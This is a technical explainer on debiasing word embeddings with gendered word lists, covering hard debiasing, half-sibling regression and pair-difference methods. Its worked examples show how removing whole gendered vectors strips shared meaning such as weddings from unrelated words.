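# Gendered word pairs in the debiasing of word embeddings, and the meaning lost with them

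## Word embeddings, gender directions and lists of gendered words

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Programs for web search, text classification and many other language tasks use such tables. The vectors come from text that people wrote, and they reproduce its gender stereotypes. In a widely used embedding of news articles, for example, *nurse* lies closer to *she* than to *he*. Since 2016 researchers have published a series of methods for removing these stereotypes, which they call debiasing. Most of the methods start with a list of gendered words, such as *mother*, *policeman* or *bride*, and use their vectors to work out which part of the embedding represents gender. But many of these words also carry other meanings, such as policing in *policeman* and weddings in *bride*. Using them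 to remove gender can remove some of that meaning too, and how much depends on the method and the choice of words.

### How an embedding represents meaning

The embedding of Google News articles that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined covers 3 million words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each. None of the 300 numbers has a meaning that a person could read off. The information lies in how the vectors stand relative to one another, and the basic measure of that is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

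u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₃₀₀v₃₀₀

The dot product is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they stand at right angles and negative when they point away from each other. It also grows with the length of the vectors, which is often a nuisance, since length has more to do with how common a word is than with what it means. Cosine similarity takes the length out:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

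Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and the result always falls between −1 and 1. Researchers often scale every vector to length one first, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. In *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, Yang and Feng (2019) report a cosine of 0.2728 between *dancer* and *nurse* in an embedding of English Wikipedia, and of 0.0891 between *dancer* and *colonel*. Researchers check whether such figures agree with human judgement by comparing them with word-similarity benchmarks, which are sets of word pairs that people have rated for similarity.

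Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The vector for *man* minus the vector for *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*, so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. In the news embedding, *man* minus *woman* is also close to *computer programmer* minus *homemaker*, a result that Bolukbasi and colleagues put in the title of their paper.

### How the vectors are learned

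The two best-known methods for producing these vectors are word2vec, which a team at Google published in 2013, and GloVe, which a team at Stanford published in 2014.

Word2vec learns word vectors by prediction. Its most common version moves a small window through the text and, at each word, adjusts the vectors to raise the word's dot product with its neighbours and lower its dot product with words drawn at random. Over a large body of text, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

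GloVe starts from counts. The program first records how often each word j occurs near each word i, and calls this number X_ij. It then looks for vectors that make the following total as small as possible, in the notation of Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, who built their own method on it:

Σ f(X_ij) (w_i·w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. Each word has one vector as the middle word (w) and another as a neighbour (w̃), and the standard software adds the two at the end. The terms b_i and b̃_j adjust for some words being common everywhere, and the weight f keeps extremely frequent combinations from dominating the sum. When the sum is small, w_i·w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j is close to the logarithm of the count.

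This formula also shows how gender gets into the vectors. Write down the approximation once for *he* and once for *she*, with the same neighbouring word j, and subtract:

(w_he − w_she)·w̃_j ≈ log(X_he,j / X_she,j) + a constant

The constant is the same for every j, so a neighbouring word that appears relatively more often near *he* than near *she* has a larger dot product with the vector for *he* minus the vector for *she*. This can happen to *captain* because most articles about captains are about men, even if no sentence in them is sexist.

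The embedding places *nurse* nearer the female words even though, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*. Writers presumably mention a nurse's sex when they find it unusual. The vector for *nurse* reflects all the contexts in which the word occurs, not just these two phrases.

Word2vec and GloVe produce *static* embeddings, so each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The noun *grandfather* and the verb in *to grandfather a regulation* have the same vector. Large language models, which compute a new vector for a word in each context, have replaced static embeddings for most demanding work. In 2025 and 2026, static embeddings are used mainly where speed and low cost matter, and in research on the associations in bodies of text, including research on bias, where experiments still use word2vec, GloVe and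 the related fastText. Ready-made tools exist for correcting such embeddings. For example, WEFE's software guide *Bias Mitigation (Debias)* explains how to run hard debiasing, the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, on one's own embedding. The lists of gendered words are also used beyond static embeddings. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) used a list from 2018 as their point of comparison when they set out to correct the text used to fine-tune language models.

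### Gender by definition and gender by association

The vectors for *mother* and *nurse* both lean towards the female side. A mother is female by definition, but a nurse can be of any gender, and the lean of *nurse* comes from the text used to train the embedding. Linguists call the gender in a word's definition its lexical gender. Debiasing methods are supposed to preserve lexical gender while removing gender associations that come only from the training text.

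Dictionaries can help distinguish words that are gendered by definition from words that are only associated with one gender. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Inferring Gender*, wrote a program that looks up a word and counts terms such as *woman* and *man* in its definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a nun as "a woman belonging to a religious order", so the program counts *nun* as feminine. It counts *nurse* as neutral, even though most nurses are women and most texts refer to them as *she*. When it combined three dictionaries, the program agreed with human labels for 84% of the words in a Wikipedia sample and 87% of the words in a list adapted from earlier research. Definitions do not always show whether a word is gendered. WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton that many of these projects use, defines *businessman* as a person engaged in business, with no mention of men, so Bartl and Leavy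 had to add a rule for words ending in *-man*. They left *actor* and *actress* out of their reference list because people now use *actor* for both sexes.

The gender that a neutral word acquires from text can be measured directly. Yang and Feng took the vector *he* minus *she* in the Wikipedia embedding, a GloVe embedding with 300 numbers per word, and computed its cosine with three words that have no gender by definition:

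| Word | Cosine with *he* − *she* |
|---|---|
| nurse | −0.2146 |
| colonel | 0.1830 |
| tree | 0.0046 |

A negative figure means a lean towards *she*, and a positive one a lean towards *he*. Even a small figure can be meaningful, because most directions in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Two directions drawn at random would typically have a cosine of around 0.06 in size. This is only a rough guide, since word vectors are not spread evenly in space, but it suggests that *nurse* and *colonel* both lean a good deal and *tree* hardly at all.

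Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same pattern across occupations in the news embedding. The occupations furthest towards *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those furthest towards *he* were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. They also asked American crowd workers which occupations were stereotypically male or female, and the workers' answers correlated moderately (0.51) with the occupations' positions in the embedding.

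The cosines of *nurse* and *nun* with the gender direction both lean female, but nothing in the geometry shows that *nun* is female by definition and *nurse* by stereotype. That information has to come from outside the embedding, which is one reason the methods need a list of gendered words.

### The gender direction and how to remove it

A pair difference is the vector of one word in a gendered pair minus the vector of the other, such as *he* minus *she*. The gender direction is the direction that represents gender in the embedding, computed from one or more pair differences. It is usually written as g and scaled to length one.

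The simplest choice is to let g be *he* minus *she*, but Bolukbasi and colleagues thought a single pair was too unreliable. If the words in every pair differed only in gender, all the pair differences would be parallel. In practice they are not, because different pairs have different associations, many words have several senses, and word counts in any finite body of text vary randomly. *Man*, for example, is also an exclamation, a word for people in general, and a verb, as in *man the station*. So they took ten pairs and used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main direction in a set of vectors. In effect, it picks the unit vector g that maximizes the sum of its squared dot products with the ten pair differences. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and they took that direction to be gender.

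Once g is fixed, removing it from a word is simple. Projection removal subtracts from a vector v the part that lies along g:

v′ = v − (v·g)g

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose vectors have three entries, g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and some occupation has the vector v = (0, −0.28, 0.96). Both vectors have length one.

- The dot product v·g is 0 × 0.6 − 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0 = −0.224, about the same lean as *nurse* has in the Wikipedia embedding.
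- The part of v along g is −0.224 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.1344, −0.1792, 0).
- Subtracting it gives v′ = (0.1344, −0.1008, 0.96).

The dot product of v′ with g is now zero. The third entry, where g is zero, is unchanged. The vector is slightly shorter, with a length of about 0.975, and Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale it to length one. They call this step neutralising and apply it to words that have no gender by definition. Hard debiasing also equalises chosen gendered pairs, so that the two words in each pair differ only in their gender component.

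The formula removes the part of a word's vector that lies along g. If g captured only gender, *nurse* would lose its female lean and keep the rest of its meaning. But if g also points slightly towards marriage, for example, every neutralised word loses a little of its relation to marriage too, and nothing in the calculation reveals the loss. The result therefore depends heavily on the words used to define g.

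### Three published lists

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten word pairs: three of pronouns (*she–he*, *her–his* and *herself–himself*), two of kinship terms (*mother–father* and *daughter–son*), four of general words for people (*woman–man*, *girl–boy*, *gal–guy* and *female–male*) and one of first names (*Mary–John*). They wanted pairs "whose definitions differ mainly in gender", and most of these come close. *Mary–John* is an exception because names have no definitions, and these two also differ in whatever else journalists wrote about people with those names.

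In 2018, Zhao and colleagues needed many more words to train a new version of GloVe that would keep gender in one reserved entry of each vector and out of all the others. They sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words, and used the male and female words to push that entry towards opposite ends of its range. The other meanings of a word such as *witches*, which is also about magic, do little harm here because the training uses only the side the word is on. They can cause harm when other researchers take the same list and treat the whole vectors as a record of gender, as Yang and Feng did.

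The paper says that the words in the lists were sorted by their WordNet definitions, but it does not say who read the definitions, how they handled borderline cases, or how they matched male words to female ones. The project's software page (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, *gn_glove*) directs readers to a folder of word files and does not describe a procedure either. The size of the lists is also slightly uncertain, because Yang and Feng count 223 words on each side, while Görge and colleagues count 222 pairs.

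The lists include *wizards* and *witches*, *bridegroom* and *bride*, and *bull* and *cow*. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) has a long list of female words, which appears to be the same one, that includes *countrywoman*, *sororal*, *witches*, *maidservant*, *mothers*, *dowry*, *menopause*, *convent*, *obstetrics* and *estrogen*. Versions that print the pairs side by side match *dowry* with *brideprice*, *feminism* with *masculism*, and *viagra* with *cialis*, although both are drugs for men. Some words appear in more than one pair, such as *brides*, which is matched with both *bridegrooms* and *grooms*. A reliance on definitions would explain some of the odder entries. A dowry is property, for example, but any definition of *dowry* has to mention a bride or a wife.

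Görge and colleagues checked the list by hand in 2025 and kept 171 of the pairs, dropping nearly a quarter. They used one annotator, and their own aim was to find words that clearly refer to groups of people. *Cow* and *bull* fail that test. *Bride* and *groom*, their own example of two proper counterparts, pass it, but these words are also closely tied to weddings. The check may therefore not have dealt with the problem of other meanings for someone who uses the shortened list on an embedding.

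**The "pure gender" pairs.** Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, did have that problem in mind. They kept the long list for one part of their method and picked a short list by hand for the part that stands for gender itself. The text of the paper gives its length as 11 pairs, but the appendix prints 20:

- *he–she*, *him–her*, *his–hers*, *himself–herself*
- *man–woman*, *boy–girl*, *guy–gal*, *male–female*, *son–daughter*, *father–mother*
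- the plurals of those last six pairs
- *sir–madam*, *gentleman–lady*, *gentlemen–ladies*, *mr–mrs*

Eight of the ten pairs from 2016 appear again in this list, but *Mary–John* does not. Anyone repeating the work has to decide which of the two reported lengths to use, and the choice could affect the result because the method uses every pair difference instead of reducing them to one direction. The list is also not quite as pure as its name suggests, since *mrs* implies that a woman is or has been married, while *mr* implies nothing about a man's marital status, and *sir* is also a title for a knight.

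### The other meaning in gendered words

Gendered words mean more than gender, and a method that uses them to find and remove gender has no built-in way to separate it from the rest of their meaning. Ding and colleagues give the example of *bride* and *bridegroom*, which are about weddings as well as gender. Similarly, *policeman* and *policewoman* both concern policing, and *wizard* and *witch* both concern magic. The two words in such pairs largely share the extra meaning, but sometimes only one word has it, as with *grandfather*, which has a legal use that *grandmother* lacks. Yang and Feng built their method on the assumption that gendered words contain little besides gender, which is plausible for *he* and *she* but much less so for *bride* or *dowry*. If the assumption fails, the method can remove part of the meaning that *church* or *honeymoon* shares with *bride*, even though the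 connection of these words with weddings is not a stereotype.

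## Why removing whole gendered words also removes their other meaning

Yang and Feng wanted to fix a weakness of projection removal. After a program subtracts the gender direction from *nurse* and *dancer*, neither word leans towards *she*, but the two still lie close together. A clustering program can therefore still sort most stereotyped words into a male and a female group, as Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019. Yang and Feng replaced the single direction with the full vectors of several hundred gendered words. Their method, half-sibling regression (HSR), predicts each ordinary word from those vectors and subtracts the prediction. This whole-word removal takes out anything the gendered words can predict, whether or not it has to do with gender.

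### A method from astronomy

HSR began as a way to find planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star dims the star very slightly, and telescope errors can hide the dip. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, estimated those errors from other stars that the same telescope had measured. Distant stars do not influence one another, so if many seem to brighten and dim together, the cause is probably the telescope. Astronomers can then use the other stars' measurements to predict the measured brightness of the star they are studying, and subtract the prediction.

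In symbols, the measured brightness is Y = Q + f(N), where Q is the star's true brightness, N is the state of the telescope and f(N) is the error it adds. The measurements of the other stars, X, also depend on N. The estimate of the true brightness is

Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X]

where E[Y | X] is the best prediction of Y from X. In a causal diagram, Y and X share one parent, N, and each has another parent of its own, which makes them half-siblings.

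Yang and Feng drew the same diagram for words:

| Role in the diagram | Astronomy | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| N, the shared cause | errors of the telescope | gender |
| X, the half-siblings | measurements of other stars | vectors of gendered words, such as *mother* |
| Y, the thing to correct | measurement of one star | vector of an ordinary word, such as *nurse* |
| Q, the thing to recover | true brightness of that star | meaning of *nurse* without gender |

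In the paper's diagram, gender influences both groups of vectors. The remaining meaning of *nurse* influences only the vector for *nurse*, and the remaining meaning of the gendered words influences only the vectors for those words. The regression treats the 300 numbers in a word's vector as 300 observations, whereas a star's observations are measurements taken at different moments.

### The steps of the algorithm

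Let V be a matrix with the vectors of the gendered words as its columns, and let y be the vector of an ordinary word. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute a weight for each gendered word: w = (VᵀV + αI)⁻¹Vᵀy.
2. Add up the gendered words with these weights to get the prediction: ĝ = Vw.
3. Subtract the prediction: y′ = y − ĝ.

The formula in step 1 is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a prediction when there are many predictors. It finds the weights w that minimize ‖y − Vw‖² + α‖w‖². The first term measures how far the prediction Vw is from y, and the second penalizes large weights. The user sets the strength of the penalty, α. The prediction follows y closely when α is small and stays near zero when α is very large.

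Yang and Feng used all the words from Zhao and colleagues' two lists, so V has 446 columns. They did not match the words into pairs, and they treated every word outside the lists as ordinary. The Wikipedia embedding that Zhao and colleagues released contains 322,636 words, so HSR changes about 322,000 vectors. Yang and Feng set α to 60 in all their experiments because "it works well in practice", and they gave no other reason.

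The method is still easy to run with the software library WEFE, which implements the same three steps, sets α to 60 by default, and leaves the choice of gendered words to the user. WEFE skips any listed word that the embedding lacks. The example in its documentation uses a list from the software of Bolukbasi and colleagues, not the Zhao lists, so someone who copies the example will not reproduce Yang and Feng's embedding.

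### The assumption behind the subtraction

The subtraction recovers Q only if the half-siblings carry no information about Q. To see why, suppose that X determines the error f(N) exactly. Then

Y − E[Y | X] = Q + f(N) − E[Q | X] − f(N) = Q − E[Q | X]

Schölkopf and colleagues proved that if X and Q are independent, E[Q | X] is the average of Q, and the method recovers the true signal up to a constant. If X and Q are dependent, the method also subtracts whatever part of Q the half-siblings can predict. The astronomers warned that this would "throw out the baby with the bathtub". For example, if two stars brighten and dim with the same period, predicting one from the other removes real periodic variation along with the telescope's errors.

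*Three-quarter Sibling Regression for Denoising Observational Data* (Shankar, Sheldon and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in counts of moths. A bright moon makes moths less likely to come to surveyors' lamps, which lowers the counts of all species. HSR could correct for this if the species were otherwise unrelated, but many fly in the same season, so predicting one species' count from another's also removes part of the seasonal pattern. The paper's method first predicts each species' count from the time of year, then applies HSR only to what is left over. In simulations where a known common cause drove the counts, this worked much better than plain HSR. However, the method requires a measurement of the common cause, such as the date of a moth survey, and word embeddings don't include a separate measurement of how closely a word relates to a topic such as weddings.

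For word vectors, *Causally Denoise Word Embeddings Using Half-Sibling Regression* (2019), which uses the same regression to remove noise, states the condition as "we require X to be independent of Q". Yang and Feng instead assumed that gendered words "contain little semantic content apart from the gender information". If that were true, the prediction could contain little besides gender.

Removing the wedding meaning in *bride* along with its gender harms words that share that meaning, such as *honeymoon*, but not unrelated words such as *carburettor*. An overall score may not reflect this selective damage. For instance, Yang and Feng's embedding did better than the original on seven of eight word-similarity benchmarks, but that does not show that it preserved the relations between wedding words.

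Ding and colleagues rejected the assumption because words such as *bride* and *bridegroom* carry meaning besides gender. They proposed using the differences between paired words instead, since subtracting one word from the other largely cancels the meaning they share. In their experiment, this method kept more of the wedding meaning than HSR did.

Their objection applies to much of the list. Hugging Face's *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, a dataset for studying gender in text, includes 222 gendered pairs that appear to come from the Zhao lists. The first 200 pairs contain 14 different words for clergy and religious houses, such as *abbess*, *monk* and *convent*, and more than 20 royal and noble titles. These pairs also include *bulls* and *cows*, *lions* and *lionesses*, and *baritone* and *mezzo*. All these words seem to carry considerable meaning besides gender.

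Ding and colleagues also objected that Yang and Feng's diagram has no arrow from gender to the rest of a word's meaning. In some words the two are connected for good reasons, as in *pregnancy*, whose link with women is part of its meaning. If gender influences the meaning that should remain, then the gendered words contain information about that meaning, and the independence condition fails even for words as plain as *he* and *she*.

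### What the method removes

The algorithm allows a more exact account of the loss. Yang and Feng do not give the following formula in their paper, but it follows from the algorithm as they printed it. Putting the three steps together gives

y′ = y − V(VᵀV + αI)⁻¹Vᵀy

The matrix V(VᵀV + αI)⁻¹ is equal to (VVᵀ + αI)⁻¹V. (Multiplying both by VVᵀ + αI on the left and by VᵀV + αI on the right gives VVᵀV + αV in each case.) Substituting this into the first line gives

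y′ = y − (VVᵀ + αI)⁻¹VVᵀy = α(VVᵀ + αI)⁻¹y

So although the algorithm computes separate weights for each ordinary word, it ends up multiplying every word by the same 300 × 300 matrix.

A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, shows what this matrix does. It finds a set of unit directions at right angles to one another, each with a number s called its singular value. The square of s is the sum of the squared dot products of all the gendered words with that direction. It is large when many gendered words have a large component there, positive or negative. Along each of these directions, HSR multiplies the component of an ordinary word by

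α / (s² + α)

With α = 60, the effect is as follows:

| s² | Share of the component that remains | Share that HSR removes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 9% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 240 | 20% | 80% |
| 540 | 10% | 90% |

The algorithm shrinks the directions along which the listed words have large components. This includes gender because the words have large gender components, and it includes directions related to weddings or royalty if the words have large components there. The formula does not refer to gender, and the algorithm would apply the same steps to a list of 446 words about sailing. It also does not use information about which columns of V are male and which are female, so exchanging the two lists would leave the result unchanged.

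The number of gendered words matters too. Any 300 independent vectors span a space with 300 dimensions, so 446 word vectors can easily span it, even if some words are repeated or missing. If they do, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any vector exactly, including those of *carburettor* and *Tuesday*. Without the ridge penalty, the prediction would then equal the original vector, and the subtraction would leave zero for every word in the vocabulary.

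Ding and colleagues describe HSR as projecting words into a space orthogonal (at right angles) to all the gendered words, but this is true only in the limit as α goes to zero. If the gendered words span all 300 dimensions, only the zero vector is orthogonal to them, so the published method has to stop short of a full projection.

How far the removal falls short depends on α and on the length of the vectors. If all 446 vectors have length one, the values of s² add up to 446, or about 1.5 per direction. With α = 60, a direction with this average value loses about 2% of its content. If the vectors have length five, the total is 11,150, the average is about 37, and the same α removes 38% of the content along an average direction. Neither the printed algorithm nor the WEFE code rescales the vectors, so someone who rescales them to length one and keeps the default α of 60 will get a much weaker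 correction than before. A shorter word list also weakens the correction, because fewer words contribute to each s².

### An example with bride, bridegroom and cake

A small example shows how the wedding meaning can shrink more than gender. Suppose that vectors have three entries, which stand for gender (positive for female), weddings and everything else:

- *bride* = (1, 2, 0)
- *bridegroom* = (−1, 2, 0)
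- *cake* = (0.3, 1, 2)

*Cake* leans slightly female and has some connection with weddings, but most of its meaning has to do with neither. An ideal method would set its first entry to zero and leave the other two unchanged.

In a regression without a penalty, the best prediction of *cake* is 0.4 times *bride* plus 0.1 times *bridegroom*, which is (0.3, 1, 0). Subtracting this from *cake* leaves (0, 0, 2). This removes the entire connection with weddings along with the gender, because *bride* and *bridegroom* together span both of those axes.

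Now set α = 2. The dot product of *cake* with *bride* is 2.3, and with *bridegroom* it is 1.7. Each gendered word has a dot product of 5 with itself and 3 with the other. Step 1 gives a weight of 0.275 for *bride* and 0.125 for *bridegroom*, so the prediction is

0.275 × (1, 2, 0) + 0.125 × (−1, 2, 0) = (0.15, 0.8, 0)

and subtracting it from *cake* leaves (0.15, 0.2, 2). The wedding entry has fallen from 1 to 0.2, a loss of 80%, while the gender entry has fallen from 0.3 to 0.15, a loss of only 50%.

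The shrinkage formula gives the same answer. On the gender axis the two words have entries of 1 and −1, so s² = 1 + 1 = 2 and the factor is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. On the wedding axis both have an entry of 2, so s² = 4 + 4 = 8 and the factor is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. The opposite signs on the gender axis don't matter, since the entries are squared. The wedding axis shrinks more because its entries are larger.

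HSR leaves the gendered words themselves unchanged, so the cosine similarity between *cake* and *bride* falls from 0.46 to 0.12. Gender also becomes more prominent relative to weddings in the part of *cake* that the regression can affect, where the ratio of the gender entry to the wedding entry rises from 0.3 to 0.75.

A different α does not solve this:

| α | Gender that remains | Wedding meaning that remains | *cake* afterwards |
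|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0% | 0% | (0, 0, 2) |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | (0.15, 0.2, 2) |
| 20 | 91% | 71% | (0.27, 0.71, 2) |

A larger α preserves more of both the wedding meaning and the gender. For any positive α, the direction with the larger s² loses the larger share. The user can therefore use α to control how much the method removes overall, but not to select gender for removal over the wedding meaning.

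### When shared meaning shrinks more than gender

The result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen for *bride* and *bridegroom*. Take any two gendered words whose vectors have the same length L, and let c be their cosine. The two relevant directions are their sum, which represents what they share, and their difference, which represents how they contrast. For these directions,

- shared meaning: s² = L²(1 + c)
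- contrast: s² = L²(1 − c)

When the cosine is positive, the shared meaning has a larger s² than the gender difference and loses more. In the example, *bride* and *bridegroom* have a cosine of 0.6, so s² is 8 for the shared meaning and 2 for the gender difference. Counterparts usually appear in similar contexts, so their cosine is normally positive.

The same would be expected of *he* and *she*, because both are singular pronouns for people and occur in much the same sentences. A short list of such words would avoid removing meaning related to weddings and policing, but removing the whole words would still remove some of what the pronouns have in common. The mechanism therefore applies to the plainest pairs too, although Ding and colleagues word their objection in terms of words with a rich second meaning.

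With a long list, HSR can remove a larger share of the gender than of the other meaning. Suppose the list has 223 pairs, every word has a gender entry of 1 or −1, and only five pairs are about weddings, each word with a wedding entry of 2 as before. All 446 words contribute to the gender axis, where s² = 446, but only ten contribute to the wedding axis, where s² = 40. With α = 60, HSR removes 88% of the gender in *cake* and 40% of its wedding meaning. This is much better than the result with a single pair, and is probably the best argument for using so many words. The loss is still considerable, and the words about religion, royalty and farm animals cause similar losses along their own directions.

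Real embeddings are less favourable than this calculation assumes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that pair differences are not parallel, so the contribution of gender spreads over several directions, each with a smaller s² than 446. Anything that most of the listed words share, such as referring to a person, also accumulates over hundreds of words. Repeated entries add further weight. *Brides* appears in three of the first 200 rows of the Hugging Face table, and the WEFE code does not remove duplicates, so a user who supplied those rows unchanged would count its wedding meaning three times.

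The method can also give a gender lean to a word that had none. In the example, *bride* and *bridegroom* had the same amount of wedding meaning. Suppose instead that *bride* is (1, 3, 0) and *bridegroom* is (−1, 1, 0), which is plausible if texts about weddings mention brides more. Wedding meaning then goes together with femaleness in the list. The word *banquet*, with the vector (0, 1, 2), has no gender lean. With α = 2, the regression predicts a female component of 0.09 from its wedding meaning, and the method subtracts it. *Banquet* ends up at about (−0.09, 0.18, 2), with a slight male lean and less than a fifth of its wedding meaning.

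The strength of these effects in a particular embedding depends on the singular values of its gendered vectors, which Yang and Feng do not report. Before running HSR, a user can easily compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix of gendered vectors and see which ordinary words lie furthest along the directions with the largest s². If those words are stereotyped occupations, the heaviest shrinkage falls roughly where the user wants it. If they are *abbey*, *coronation* and *honeymoon*, α/(s² + α) gives the share of their component along each direction that would survive.

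## Using the difference between paired words instead

Ding and colleagues built their method, DeSIP, on the differences between paired words. In the three-entry example, where *bride* is (1, 2, 0) and *bridegroom* is (−1, 2, 0), the difference is

(1, 2, 0) − (−1, 2, 0) = (2, 0, 0)

Subtracting one paired word's vector from the other's cancels the wedding entries. Removing the projection of *cake* onto this difference changes it from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 2), which is the ideal result. HSR with α = 2 gave (0.15, 0.2, 2).

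For any pair of words, call the two vectors a and b, their mean m and their difference d = a − b. Then a = m + d/2 and b = m − d/2, so whatever the two words share equally is in m and not in d. HSR uses the full vectors, which contain both m and d. A method that uses only differences drops m, so it no longer matters how much meaning the two words share.

### Hard debiasing already uses differences

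The hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracts in the same way, although the formula in their algorithm does not look like it. For each pair, the algorithm computes the mean μ of the two words and subtracts it from both. For any words a and b, this gives

a − μ = (a − b)/2 and b − μ = −(a − b)/2

Each centred word is half the pair difference, with a plus or a minus sign. The algorithm then combines the pairs into one matrix, which works out as

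C = ¼ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

where dᵢ is the difference of pair i, and takes the main direction of C as the gender direction g. The factor of ¼ has no effect on the direction. With *bride* and *bridegroom* as the only pair, g is exactly the gender axis. Without centring, the main direction would be the wedding axis, where the two words have their largest entries, and neutralising would strip ordinary words of weddings and leave their gender alone.

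Ding and colleagues' objection to gendered words therefore applies to HSR but not to the neutralising step of hard debiasing, where g does not include the shared part of the meaning.

The equalising step causes a different problem, because it removes meaning from the gendered words themselves. It replaces the non-gender parts of the two words with their average, so both keep the meaning they share but lose any meaning that only one of them had. In an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a language model should give *to grandfather a regulation* a higher probability than *to grandmother a regulation*. After equalising, the embedding no longer supports that distinction.

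A new implementation of the first step can lose the gender direction, because standard software for principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. If the inputs are ten differences that all run from female to male, their average is a good estimate of that direction. The software removes it and finds the main way in which the pairs disagree. Supplying both words of each pair, after subtracting the pair's average from each, avoids this because these inputs already average to zero.

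### What does not cancel

Subtraction cancels only what the two words have in equal amounts. Suppose that the text connects brides with weddings more strongly than bridegrooms, so that *bridegroom* is (−1, 1, 0) while *bride* is still (1, 2, 0). The difference is now (2, 1, 0), which points partly towards weddings. Removing it from *cake* takes three steps:

- The dot product of *cake* with the difference is 0.3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.6.
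- The squared length of the difference is 5, so the part of *cake* along it is (1.6/5) × (2, 1, 0) = (0.64, 0.32, 0).
- Subtracting this part leaves (−0.34, 0.68, 2).

*Cake* has lost 32% of its wedding meaning and now leans slightly male instead of slightly female. HSR does worse on the same mismatched pair, removing 73% of the wedding meaning with α = 2.

To see how the damage depends on the size of the mismatch, let r be the wedding entry of the difference divided by its gender entry. A word with gender entry a and wedding entry b then ends up with

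- wedding: (b − ra)/(1 + r²)
- gender: −r times the new wedding entry

For *cake*, the results are:

| r | Gender afterwards | Wedding meaning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.35 |

A small mismatch removes little meaning but creates a noticeable false lean. At r = 0.1, *cake* keeps 96% of its wedding meaning but now leans towards the male side about a third as much as it used to lean towards the female side. This would hardly change the score on a word-similarity benchmark. Checking the cosine between *cake* and the removed direction wouldn't reveal it either, because that cosine is zero by construction, however badly the direction is tilted.

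The shared meaning also fails to cancel fully when the paired vectors have different lengths. If *bridegroom* has the same direction as in the original example but half the length, it becomes (−0.5, 1, 0), the difference is (1.5, 1, 0), and *cake* loses 45% of its wedding meaning. Scaling both words to length one before subtracting fixes this completely. For the mismatched pair above, it cuts the loss from 32% to 7%, although *cake* still ends up with a male lean of 0.15. Hard debiasing includes this scaling, but in *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) found it unnecessary in their experiments.

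Real pairs differ in more than gender. *Wizard* can mean an expert or a program that guides a user through an installation, while *witch* appears in accounts of trials and persecution and is used as an insult. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's largely cancels their shared association with magic, but leaves the associations with software and persecution. *Policeman* was long the ordinary word for any officer, whereas writers tend to use *policewoman* when the officer's sex is part of the story. The difference between them therefore includes a contrast between routine crime reports and articles about women in the police.

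Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even *male* lies on the female side of their gender direction, though not as far along as *female*. They suggest this is because writers use *male* in phrases such as *male nurse*, or in reports of attacks on women. The mismatch within a pair can also reflect a stereotype. In the news embedding, *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, by a wider margin than for other pairs, so the difference between the two grandparent vectors includes some association with childcare. Whether a user wants to remove that association along with gender depends on the purpose, but subtraction does not separate stereotypes from second senses.

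### Differences in word frequency

A mismatch in the two words' frequencies is easier to test, because an experimenter can change a word's frequency without changing its contexts. Wang and colleagues trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, added extra copies of sentences containing *boy*, and trained it again. The length of *boy* minus *girl* changed by 5.8%, about three times the 1.8% change for *man* minus *woman*. The smaller change gives a rough idea of how much a difference moves for unrelated reasons, such as the randomness of training. The cosines between *boy* minus *girl* and the other pair differences also shifted more than the cosines among those other differences. Repeating the experiment with *daughter* gave a similar result.

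Many standard pairs are far from balanced. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted gendered words in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. Seven of the pairs that Ding and colleagues treat as pure gender appear in their counts:

| Pair | Male word | Female word | Male count ÷ female count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *he–she* | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
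| *his–hers* | 9,603,118 | 5,706 | 1,683 |
| *him–her* | 1,811,552 | 3,720,408 | 0.5 |
| *son–daughter* | 541,828 | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| *man–woman* | 443,881 | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| *male–female* | 181,471 | 282,159 | 0.6 |
| *boy–girl* | 124,326 | 141,616 | 0.9 |

The pair *his–hers* is by far the worst. *His* can stand before a noun or alone, but *hers* can only stand alone, so they differ in grammar as well as frequency. The 2016 list pairs *his* with *her*, which reduces the ratio to 2.6, though *her* is also the counterpart of *him*.

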